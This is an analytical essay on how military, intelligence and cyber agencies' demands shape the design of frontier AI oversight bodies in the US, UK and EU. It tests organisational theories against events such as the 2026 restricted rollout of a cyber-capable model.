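# How security and defence demands shape the internal design of AI oversight institutions

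## The oversight bodies and what security agencies want from them

Since 2023 the United States, Britain and the European Union have each set up a small public body to oversee frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series. The American and British bodies can test only what developers agree to share, while the European one can demand information and impose fines. All three work on matters that also concern armed forces, intelligence agencies and network defenders, since a model that finds software flaws for a bank's security team can also find them for a foreign intelligence service.

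Military, intelligence and cyber agencies want AI oversight bodies to give them warnings, early use of models and a say in decisions, and to keep some results secret. Each of these demands can affect how a body is built, from the wording of its tasks to the people it may hire. Security demands may dominate the design, or industry pressure and White House politics may explain more of it. The answer depends on organisational details that the news rarely covers.

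### Four bodies and their names

The British government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park, and put it inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute has no statutory powers; its staff test a model when the developer gives them access. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) at the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of defence and foreign-policy leaders. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, includes Kyle's assurance that the institute's work would not change.

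The American body also dates from 2023, when the Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* sets out its tasks. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers and cannot compel them. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, in 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026.

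In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The probable reason is a September 2026 executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (ExecutiveGov, *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*). The order is number 14434 (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). The list of tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches Lutnick's June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Little beyond the vocabulary seems to have changed, and CAISI is still the handier name.

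The EU AI Office is the only one of these bodies with enforcement powers. The European Commission created it in early 2024 and houses it in its digital-policy department. Under the AI Act, the Commission, acting through the Office, can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. The Commission has been able to use these enforcement powers since August 2026. The Act excludes systems built or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and national security remains the responsibility of the member states.

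The AI Security Center is a different sort of body because it belongs to a security agency, the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA is the signals-intelligence and cyber agency within the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Clark (2023) reported in *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* that General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the centre in September 2023. It is part of the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, and its first publication, which the NSA (2024) released with partner agencies at home and abroad, was a guide to deploying AI systems securely. The centre focuses on AI inside military and intelligence networks and at defence contractors. It issues advice and seeks partnerships but has no general power over AI developers. Its current name, given in the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security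 Center*, follows the same change of vocabulary as CAISI's. Its place in the agency may also change. Prensa Libre's *NSA prepara su mayor reestructuración interna en al menos una década* reports that the present director, General Joshua Rudd, has planned five new organisations within the NSA, one of them for AI, though officials could not say whether these would replace existing divisions.

### Warning, early access, operational use and denial

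The least contentious thing security agencies want is a warning, before a model's public release, if it can help someone break into a power grid or produce a chemical weapon. They cannot easily find this out alone. Developers keep much of what they know about their models secret for competitive reasons, as the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out, and the rest tends to circulate among specialists. Pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model's capabilities and safeguards before release, is therefore valuable to the agencies. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards might otherwise hide.

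Besides information about a model's dangers, people who defend networks want the model itself before attackers get it, so that they can scan their own systems and patch the holes it finds. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) provides for a voluntary arrangement of this kind, under which the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

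Agencies also want models for their own operations. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) summarises a memorandum in which Trump ordered military and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors. He also told them to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify a system on which the armed forces depend. A month earlier, the defence department had announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their products on its classified networks. Agencies make these demands mainly of the companies. An oversight body matters to them as a supplier of test results or a possible source of delay.

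Security agencies also want to deny AI capabilities to adversaries. According to Clark, when Nakasone announced the NSA centre, he spoke of making sure that foreign actors "can't steal America's innovative AI capabilities". Denial means protecting model files and training methods from theft, and sometimes withholding a model from the general public, since a hostile intelligence service could open an account. CAISI has the related job of assessing how capable adversaries' own models are and whether they contain backdoors. In 2026, it assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

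These demands are hard to reconcile. Giving defenders early access to a dangerous model means more people have it, which makes it harder to keep from anyone else. An agency that breaks into foreign computers can use a software flaw only until it is fixed, whereas defenders want it fixed. The NSA does both jobs, so an oversight body that receives a security view on a model may be hearing from only one office, and another office in the same agency might have asked for the opposite.

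### Mythos Preview and the scramble of 2026

All four demands were on record before 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview made them urgent. In April 2026 its developer, Anthropic, kept the model from general release and gave it to about 40 organisations, only 12 of which it named. Kanchwala's *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that the company considered the model's offensive cyber capabilities too dangerous for wider distribution. Experts cited in the Indian Express' *US security agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) said the danger was that a model that writes code at a high level can both find a vulnerability and work out how to exploit it. Working out the exploit had previously required scarce human specialists, and governments could count on that scarcity to limit the number of serious attackers.

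Anthropic's word alone is weak evidence that its model was dangerous, because a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it. The reaction of officials suggests that they believed the claim. According to the Institute for Progress, after the release of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the White House hastily assembled an interagency task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. The institute was arguing for a larger CAISI budget, so it had reason to portray the government as unready. Still, the release of a second model by a rival company mattered because it meant that no single firm's caution could contain the problem.

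Some agencies got access to Anthropic's Mythos model and others did not, by no visible rule. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks and helps protect critical infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities, did not have the model two weeks into the rollout, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), though Anthropic had briefed the agency on it. CAISI was reportedly testing the model by then, and the NSA was using it, although the defence department had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant to keep the military and its contractors away from a supplier. In the dispute behind the label, the department had reportedly insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted to restrict its use for mass domestic surveillance and for developing autonomous weapons.

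The report on the NSA was based on anonymous sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. If it is correct, part of the defence department was relying on a company that the department's leadership was trying to shut out. In June, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a further claim that the agency was using the model for its own cyberattacks and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency.

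The confusion lasted into the summer. Agency technology chiefs complained that the White House had given them no clear direction on how to obtain or use the model (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*). In June CISA's access was still only "imminent" (Defense One, 2026), while Anthropic was already extending its programme to partners in other countries. Later that month parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, a separate and later model, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

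According to Kanchwala, the NSA's British counterparts said they had access through UK AISI. That oversight body already had a working relationship with the developer. In the United States, by contrast, the NSA appears to have been on Anthropic's own list of recipients. Agencies that get models through an oversight body have a standing reason to care how it is run, while agencies that can go directly to the company may have less need to control the body.

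Washington began to build official channels that spring. CAISI signed its new testing agreements in May, and Trump issued his order in June. On 25 June the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would give CAISI a basis in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Some of this effort predated Mythos Preview. The administration had asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI before the model appeared, and Commerce had brought the security agencies into joint testing as early as 2024.

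### A security mandate without security control

That joint testing shows why the subject a body works on should be considered separately from whom it answers to. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) formed a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). It covered nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks and conventional military capabilities. Its members included the NSA, the defence department's AI office, CISA, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health. But the civilian institute chaired the taskforce, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part under CAISI's leadership.

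A body's mandate is the set of tasks and risks that a law, order or minister assigns to it. A mandate about security risks defines what its staff look for, but not who can instruct or overrule them. Civilian bodies often investigate dangers of military concern. A public-health laboratory, for example, can study anthrax without taking orders from the army. Conversely, a body with a broad civilian mandate would be under security control if an intelligence agency could veto anything it wanted to publish. The word "security" in UK AISI's name, or a list of tasks headed by cyber and chemical weapons, is therefore weak evidence of who controls a body.

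Chairing a taskforce is weak evidence that an oversight body controls its work. Members of the TRAINS taskforce contribute expertise, equipment and people, and a chair who cannot run the most sensitive tests without them may have little control over what the taskforce does. An assessment therefore needs to check both the body's formal position and how much it depends on the other members.

### How to tell whether security demands dominate

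Security demands dominate an oversight body when security agencies usually prevail in conflicts with developers, civilian ministers or the body's own scientists. Domination is stronger than influence, which any agency with a seat on a taskforce has. Most of these conflicts happen out of public view, but laws, budgets, organisation charts and publication records show how a government has arranged to settle them.

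One sign of security influence is who sets an oversight body's agenda. If the staff choose which models and dangers to examine, they will probably spend some of their time on risks of no military interest, such as unfair decisions about job applicants. If a defence or intelligence agency supplies the list of tests, and work outside it declines, security demands are directing the body regardless of its founding documents.

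Decision rights, meaning the formal authority to settle a question rather than just be consulted on it, matter more. The two are easy to confuse in government documents, where long lists of officials act "in coordination with" one another, so it helps to identify the one official who makes the final decision. Under Order 14409, for example, the NSA director decides which models have cyber capabilities that pass a classified threshold and therefore count as "covered frontier models". The effect of the decision matters as much as who makes it, because the power to label a model gives an agency less control than the power to delay its release.

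Control over results can be just as effective and attracts less notice. It includes deciding who reads the full report of a test, who reads it first and who can stop its publication. Classification legally restricts information to people with a security clearance and a need to know. It can keep a finding from Parliament or Congress as a whole, other scientists and the public, even when civilians did the work.

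Security agencies can also influence an oversight body more slowly, through its staff and funding. An agency that picks the body's director, lends it half its engineers or decides who gets a clearance can shape its judgement without giving it instructions. A body funded by the legislature can refuse a commission, whereas one that depends on selling tests to other departments has to please its customers. The Institute for Progress lists such sales as a stopgap for CAISI. But a defence ministry that pays for a laboratory and leaves its programme alone does not dominate it, so money should count for less than a veto.

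Any of these tests can also show that a body answers to someone other than a security agency. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that two former officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Such an arrangement reduces a body's independence, but it is a case of security domination only if the office is passing on what the military, intelligence or cyber agencies want.

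## Theories of how outside pressure changes an organisation from within

When a security agency can stop an oversight body from publishing, someone gave it that power, often for several reasons. For more than a century, social scientists have studied how such arrangements come about, mostly in armies, companies and regulators. They disagree about why outside pressure changes an organisation, and so about which parts of an oversight body are likely to change first.

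### States under military pressure

The oldest of these theories concerns whole states. The German historian Otto Hintze set it out in a lecture in Dresden in February 1906, available in Spanish as *Organización Militar y Organización del Estado* (Hintze, 2006). He argued that every state was originally an organisation for war. Once farming and trade had grown, fighting became the work of one part of society, and the question was how much that part could demand of the rest. Hintze thought the answer depended on a country's class structure and its position among other states. He thought historians who looked only at class conflict had missed the stronger influence of pressure from abroad, which had often suppressed conflicts at home or forced the parties to compromise.

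His main case is Prussia. Until the middle of the seventeenth century, European rulers mostly hired mercenaries for particular wars, and these armies had no lasting place in the state. Rivalry between the great powers then made the danger of war permanent, so rulers began to keep standing armies. The monarch took over the appointment of officers from colonels who had run their regiments as private businesses, and his own commissaries took over pay and supply. Maintaining the army became the main task of the state's finances, and the need for more tax revenue gave the crown a reason to direct trade and industry. The army's offices also spread into civil government. Provincial authorities grew out of the military commissariat, and a Prussian tax councillor also had the title of war councillor. Former officers became provincial councillors and even ministers, while retired non-commissioned officers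 and disabled veterans filled the lower posts.

England developed differently. Protected by the Channel, it needed a navy more than a large standing army, and it kept its parliament and local self-government. Hintze attributed this difference mainly to the foreign situation.

If the argument holds for agencies as well as states, we would expect an oversight body to become more military as its government comes to fear a rival power. Money would move first, towards tasks the armed forces care about, and officials from security agencies would later take civilian posts. The Prussian titles are a useful comparison because they accompanied a real change in who held the posts.

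The main objection to Hintze's theory is that countries in similar danger have organised themselves very differently. In *The second image reversed* (1978), the political scientist Peter Gourevitch compared Prussia and Poland, which had similarly exposed borders and a similar place in the European economy. Prussia built a powerful military monarchy, while Poland kept the liberum veto, which let a single member of parliament block its business. Poland's neighbours eventually divided the country among themselves. A defender of Hintze can reply that Poland's fate shows the pressure was real, and that he never made it the only cause. In his account of the ancient world, external pressure produced change only where institutions were flexible enough. Rome extended citizenship because it needed soldiers, while Sparta, which also lived by war, settled into a fixed order and stopped growing.

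Gourevitch asked how war and trade shape a country's domestic structure, reversing what political scientists called "second image" explanations, which traced war to domestic structure. He compared war to a market because both favour some forms of organisation over others. He also recalled an old argument that foreign danger and involvement abroad tend to give a king or president more power, because defence seems to need speed, secrecy and a single authority, which a representative assembly cannot easily supply. On this reasoning, we would expect an oversight body that takes on defence work to report more to the head of government and less to the legislature.

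Countries can respond to the same outside pressure in different ways, and Gourevitch argues that their choice depends on domestic politics. An external shock changes what different groups want and how much they can offer one another. Leaders need enough support to stay in power, so they assemble a coalition, and the bargains that hold it together alter the policy. His example from trade is the fall in prices between 1873 and 1896. In Britain, cheap foreign grain weakened the landed aristocracy and hastened democratic reform, whereas landowners and industrialists in France and Germany obtained high tariffs and kept their position.

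An oversight body's design should then depend on which coalition can use a security scare to its advantage. A model with alarming cyber capabilities might strengthen officials who already wanted more testing, or those who wanted the government to buy the model quickly. Governments that face the same model could therefore end up with quite different oversight bodies.

Different pressures can also produce similar institutions. Gourevitch cites the historian Perry Anderson, who argued that absolute monarchy was a way to protect the nobility during a crisis of feudalism in western Europe, but a response to war in eastern Europe. Two oversight bodies may likewise have the same organisation chart because of different pressures.

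This flexibility is also the theory's main weakness, because in hindsight one can nearly always find a coalition that benefited and credit it with the result. Researchers can avoid this by identifying the groups and their demands before looking at the outcome, then checking whether the design followed the demands of the group that gained strength. Gourevitch warned against a related mistake. Some scholars had explained America's turn to free trade after 1945 by a shift of power from Congress to the presidency. He suspected that something else had caused both, because many American interests were moving towards free trade anyway. A transfer of authority to a security agency might similarly coincide with a new policy without causing it.

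### Organisations that depend on others

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik based resource dependence theory on the risk that organisations will run out of things they need. No organisation produces everything it uses, so it has to obtain money, materials, information or permission from others. It depends more on a supplier when the resource is more important, the supplier has more freedom to decide who gets it, and there are fewer other sources. A supplier can attach conditions when an organisation depends on it heavily.

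The conditions then change the organisation from within. Pfeffer and Salancik used the idea of a dominant coalition, the groups whose wishes usually settle an organisation's decisions. The lecture notes *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power* trace the idea to Richard Cyert and James March, and add that some groups in the coalition have more say than others. People who can secure the scarcest resource gain influence over colleagues who cannot. They tend to win the senior posts, where they can reshape departments and priorities to suit the supplier. Managers who dislike this can look for other suppliers, merge with a supplier, or lobby for a law that guarantees the resource.

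According to the theory, any group that an oversight body depends on can influence it, not only security agencies. CAISI needs access to unreleased models, so a developer has power over it when it threatens to stop sharing them. CAISI also needs security clearances and classified knowledge of how foreign attackers work, which few sources outside the security agencies can provide. Congress appropriates its funding. The EU AI Office has legal powers, so it should depend less on developers. Security influence should therefore be greatest in tests that require classified information, and industry influence should be greatest where developers provide access voluntarily.

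The organisation theorists Scott and Davis point out that two organisations can each hold power over the other when each needs what the other has, so one can gain without the other losing. Britain may be an example. Its signals-intelligence officials reportedly got Mythos Preview through UK AISI, which needs knowledge that only intelligence agencies have. Because the officials rely on the institute, they also have a reason not to damage its relations with the developers.

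Critics complain that resource dependence is an attractive metaphor that researchers seldom test. Almost anything can count as a resource, so an analyst can always find one that explains the result. Scott and Davis partly answer this criticism, since an analyst who knows how much two organisations exchange and what alternatives each has can estimate their power over each other fairly precisely. Wry (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, defends the theory on other grounds, arguing that it makes a distinctive contribution to the study of organisations facing competing demands. An oversight body caught between developers, ministers and intelligence agencies is in this position. The theory is easiest to defend against the critics if the analyst lists the body's suppliers, and the substitutes for each, before asking who got their way.

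An organisation may also change without needing anything in particular from anyone. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked why organisations become so alike. They focused on the organisational field, a recognisable group of organisations in the same line of activity together with their suppliers, customers and regulators. Once a field has formed, people who try to improve their organisations tend to make them more similar, even if the result is no more efficient. DiMaggio and Powell described three processes that lead to this.

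Coercive pressure comes from organisations that a body depends on and from wider expectations in society. A ministry may require a particular reporting form, or a funder may insist on a security department. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. When goals are vague and nobody knows which methods work, copying a respected organisation takes little effort and is easy to defend. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members learn the same methods, read the same journals and move between employers. Whichever group does most of the hiring will probably bring its own norms, such as a university evaluator's habit of publishing or a former intelligence analyst's habit of sharing information only with people who need it.

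Imitation is likely in AI oversight because the goals are broad and the science of testing is immature. The American body dropped the word "safety" from its name four months after the British one did. Imitation could explain this, but so could a wish in both governments to sound tougher and friendlier to business. Telling these explanations apart would require evidence that American officials had the British change in mind.

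Statistical reviews of empirical work on the theory have found strong support for imitation but mixed support for coercive and professional pressure. Boxenbaum notes in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that many researchers also reversed the causal order, treating similarity as the reason practices spread rather than a possible result. A deeper problem is that organisations that look alike may behave differently. Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt approved structures partly to gain legitimacy and resources, then decouple them from the work. For example, a hospital might set up a quality committee that has no effect on how its surgeons operate.

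The usual reply is that decoupling limits the theory but does not refute it, because even a ceremonial structure shows which audience the organisation wants to please. Peter Kyle in effect promised decoupling when he said that UK AISI's work would not change with its name. One could check that promise against what the institute tested and published afterwards.

### Agencies as political bargains

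These accounts describe how an agency adapts to its surroundings after it is created. Terry Moe, an American political scientist, looked instead at the people who design it. In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), he argued that a public agency's design is a settlement between political winners and losers, neither of whom is mainly trying to make the agency effective.

The groups with enough votes to create an agency may lose the next election, and an agency with wide discretion would then serve their opponents. So they protect it in advance with detailed instructions in law, fixed terms for its leaders, and professional staff whose views they trust. These protections also make the agency rigid. In the American system, the groups that oppose the agency often have enough power to demand concessions for letting the law through. They ask for divided authority, compulsory consultation,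 appeals and frequent reports, all of which slow the agency down. Presidents want agencies that respond to them, so they add layers of political appointees and review by their own offices.

One of Moe's cases was the workplace safety law that Congress passed in 1970. Unions wanted a strong regulator in the Labor Department. Business groups could not stop the bill, but they could alter it. The final law put enforcement in the Labor Department, appeals in a separate commission and research in another department. This division makes more sense as a compromise than as a design for efficiency.

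For a body like CAISI, this theory predicts that safety advocates will want a statute, protected funding and duties to publish. Developers who fear regulation will want its work to stay voluntary, and perhaps want several other agencies to have a right to object to it. A president will want to keep control of the body. Moe's *Political Institutions: The Neglected Side of the Story* (1990) extends the argument to Britain. A British government with a majority can rewrite almost any law its predecessor made, so a statute protects an agency less and politicians have less reason to write detailed rules into it. That fits UK AISI's position, since it sits inside a ministry and has no founding law of its own, though a government might choose the same arrangement because it is quick.

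Moe's account seems to need organised interest groups and a law for them to fight over, but ministers or presidents created the American and British AI bodies without legislation. Moe would reply that presidents act alone to avoid the compromises that passing a law requires. The bargaining then begins when somebody proposes a statute. The House bill to give CAISI a legal basis is therefore a better test of his account than the centre's creation, since amendments to the bill would show who asked for which constraint.

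Amy Zegart, another political scientist, argued that security agencies come out of a different kind of contest, mainly between the president and existing agencies. Her book *Flawed by Design* (1999) covers the origins of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council. Few interest groups follow intelligence work closely, because much of it is secret and it seldom affects their members directly. Members of Congress gain few votes from it. The president, however, is responsible for the nation's safety, and the existing agencies have their own powers to protect.

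An existing agency, such as a military service, can devote itself to protecting its own position, while a president has a crowded agenda and must choose which fights to have. After the Second World War, President Truman wanted to unify the armed forces, but the navy resisted because it feared losing its independence. The National Security Act of 1947 reflected that conflict. It let each service defend its interests within the Joint Chiefs, and it required the new CIA to coordinate intelligence without real control over the older intelligence units. In Zegart's account, how these institutions later developed depended on their original design, on the continuing interests of the president, Congress and the agencies, and on outside events.

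Her theory suggests that security agencies may prefer a weak civilian body for AI oversight to one that they run. If the civilian body could delay a model they wanted, or order them to share information, they would have good reason to limit it to advice and coordination. Each agency on a testing taskforce with only those powers, for example, could keep its best information to itself. The theory also suggests that a design fixed during an emergency would probably outlast the emergency.

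Zegart's evidence comes from three American organisations that grew out of the politics of the 1940s. Congress did reform one of them, the Joint Chiefs, in the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, but she treats that reform as an exception that took nearly forty years and unusual political conditions. Her answer defends her claim that such designs are hard to change. It gives less reason to think that the same contest takes place over CAISI, a civilian testing centre in the Commerce Department that companies and their lobbyists watch closely. CAISI has features of both national security and domestic agencies, and Moe's interest groups may matter as much there as Zegart's agencies.

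### When one task is easier to measure

An organisation can also change direction while its law, leaders and official tasks remain the same. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed how in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employer wants a worker to do several things, but can observe only results, not effort, and measures some results better than others. The worker divides effort according to how well each task is rewarded and how burdensome it is. If the tasks compete for time and energy, a larger reward for one draws effort away from the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for instance, may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

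Suppose that an employer can measure cyber testing, with some error, but cannot measure work on societal harms at all. The best reward for each unit of measured cyber performance, *b*, is then:

*b* = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂) / [1 + *r*σ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂² / C₂₂)]

Here B₁ is the value of a little more effort on cyber tests and B₂ the value of a little more effort on societal harms. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much more burdensome one task becomes as the worker does more of the other. The worker's dislike of risk is *r*, and σ² is the amount of error in the cyber measure. The formula assumes that the worker will do some societal work without a reward.

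A noisier measure makes the denominator larger and so lowers the best reward, because the worker's pay would depend more on luck. Less obviously, the numerator shrinks as the unmeasured work becomes more valuable (B₂ rises), so the incentive for the measured work should be weaker. If B₁ is 10 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is one half, the numerator is 10 − 4 = 6 when B₂ is 8. When B₂ is 20, the numerator is zero, and the employer should not reward cyber results at all.

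A simpler example, also with invented numbers, shows the neglect itself. An evaluator has forty hours a week, in four blocks of ten. Each further block on the same subject adds less to the public's benefit:

| Block spent on the subject | Public benefit from cyber tests | Public benefit from work on societal harms |
|---|---:|---:|
| First | 50 | 40 |
| Second | 30 | 25 |
| Third | 15 | 10 |
| Fourth | 5 | 5 |

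The best plan is two blocks of each, with a benefit of 80 + 65 = 145. But the evaluator's managers can easily see whether a model broke into a test network, and they give 10 points of credit for a block of cyber tests. A block spent studying, say, whether a model gradually distorts its users' political judgement seldom produces a clear result and earns 4 points. Two blocks of each would earn the evaluator 28 points, while four blocks of cyber tests would earn 40. An evaluator who cares only about credit therefore spends the whole week on cyber tests, and the public benefit falls from 145 to 100.

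If a security agency starts to praise cyber results, so that each block of cyber work earns 15 points, the evaluator's week stays the same, but the neglect of societal work becomes harder to reverse because managers must offset a difference of 11 points per block, up from 6. They could reward societal work more, but with a poor measure they might end up rewarding long reports of little value. Cutting the cyber credit to 4 points would remove the evaluator's reason to resist an even split. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested separating the jobs. One evaluator could spend twenty hours on cyber tests alone and another twenty hours on societal harms alone, which would restore the benefit of 145 if both did their work.

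Holmström and Milgrom's model can apply even to public scientists, who rarely earn a bonus for each test and many of whom choose the work because they care about it. The model allows for people who work without a bonus, and its rewards need not be money. A director who wants next year's budget may favour work that produces a number for ministers, and a young researcher may favour work that leads to a better job. The model is more likely to be too crude where staff can choose their own projects and little depends on the results. Cyber tests also lose some of their advantage if they become less informative, for instance once every new AI model passes them.

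In Holmström and Milgrom's model, any minister, company or newspaper that gives more attention to countable results could produce the same neglect as a security agency. If work on societal harms shrank after a government removed it from the mandate, the removal is the simpler explanation. A decline while the work was still in the mandate would be better evidence for the model.

### What the theories predict for an oversight body

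The theories overlap, and a single reform could fit several of them. They differ most clearly on who holds power. Hintze's account suggests that military habits and personnel will appear inside civilian offices, while Zegart's suggests that older agencies will keep a civilian body at a distance and give it little power. In Pfeffer and Salancik's account, a company with no formal authority may have more influence than either the military or the older agencies. The predictions in the table extend these theories to AI oversight, which none of these scholars was writing about.

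| Theory | Mandate | Command | Secrecy | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hintze: military competition | Military tasks grow as fear of a rival state grows | Civilian offices adopt military procedures and priorities | Restrictions tighten as the threat increases | Former officers and security officials take civilian posts |
| Gourevitch: outside shocks and domestic coalitions | Countries facing the same threat choose different tasks | Authority moves towards the head of government | The executive tells the legislature less | Leaders appoint allies of the winning coalition |
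| Pfeffer and Salancik: resource dependence | Tasks follow the wishes of the supplier that is hardest to replace | Suppliers gain influence without formal authority | Companies protect trade secrets and agencies protect classified facts | People who can deal with the main supplier rise |
| DiMaggio and Powell: pressures towards similarity | Bodies copy one another's lists of tasks | Organisation charts converge across countries | Publication habits follow the staff's profession | Bodies hire people with similar training and careers |
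| Moe: political winners and losers | Compromise leaves detailed limits or conflicting tasks | Winners seek protection, losers seek vetoes and presidents seek control | Opponents demand reports and reviews | Winners favour professionals who share their aims |
| Zegart: rivalry among security agencies | Older agencies confine the body to advice and coordination | The body cannot give orders to older agencies | Older agencies withhold their best information from the body | Staff on loan remain loyal to their home agencies |
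| Holmström and Milgrom: competing tasks | Official tasks stay the same while effort moves to countable ones | Neglect occurs without any new chain of command | Staff favour results that reach the people who reward them, even in secret | Teams for measurable work grow faster |

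## How security demands redraw the mandate

Before an AI evaluator can act on an official's worry about chemical weapons, someone must decide which models to examine, what a user might try to do with them and which results would be alarming. Typically, a minister or president names the danger, the oversight body's staff turn it into tasks that a model can pass or fail, and a developer supplies the model. For example, the staff might test for cyberattack risk by checking whether a model can break into a test network. This process tends to leave out harms that no powerful official names or that nobody can turn into a test.

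### Britain's new remit

When the British government launched its institute in November 2023, it described risks ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to a complete loss of human control over AI. The American institute was also founded with a broad aim, to lead national efforts on AI safety and trust, including the evaluation of advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

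Peter Kyle narrowed the range of subjects for the renamed British institute in February 2025. The UK government gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would assess risks with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's scientific organisation. It would also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study problems such as people using AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

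Only part of this change meets a demand from a military, intelligence or national cyber agency. The Home Office team deals with crime, which is mainly a matter for the police. A minister who calls both kinds of work "security" can present a laboratory that studies weapons as one that also protects people from fraud.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge programme. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Anyone can download an open model, so the institute can test it without the developer's permission.

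### Was it mostly a change of name?

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said when the UK government announced the new name that its focus had been on security "from the start". Kyle's statement to Onwurah gives this some support. He said the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had risen clearly over the previous 18 months, and officials could hardly have known that unless someone had been measuring them before the renaming. But both men had reason to stress continuity, because the institute relied on scientists who had joined a "safety" institute and on developers who had agreed to work with one.

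The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, objected that leaving out bias could leave some harms to people and society unaddressed. Kyle's letter only partly answers this objection, because a programme that supports new remedies for bias does a different job from evaluators who can test a model before its release. If an unreleased model treats some job applicants unfairly, the AI Security Institute's staff may be the only British officials able to notice, but looking for such problems has not been part of their focus since February 2025.

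The institute's publications since then partly support Hogarth. They include research on AI's effects on society and on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Alignment fits the new remit well, because Kyle also warned Onwurah of risks that might come "from the models themselves". Research on societal effects fits less easily, though some of it has a security use. For instance, a study of how well chatbots persuade people could interest officials who worry about foreign propaganda.

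The scientists could evidently study dangers beyond those in the minister's announcement. However, their publications cannot show how much staff time moved to weapons and crime, and a few researchers can keep working on a subject for years after it has stopped being a priority. Hogarth's claim is credible for the institute's core work, but the exclusion of bias, the crime team and the instruction to test models of any origin were real changes.

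Security agencies may not have asked for the new remit, since a government that wanted to stay close to Washington and attract AI companies had its own reasons to talk less about bias. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* reported that Kyle spoke only days after a summit in Paris where Britain and the United States had refused to sign an agreement on inclusive and sustainable AI. He also announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services.

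### The American list

In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" favours dangers that a test can show over those that emerge slowly among millions of users. The instruction thus pushed CAISI directly towards measurable work, without the gradual drift in Holmström and Milgrom's model.

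The TRAINS taskforce had covered all of these dangers since 2024. MeriTalk reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a hearing that the institute had "many of the same functions" under both administrations. Most of what Howard Lutnick added concerned rivals abroad. CAISI was to compare American systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign AI and assess the state of international competition.

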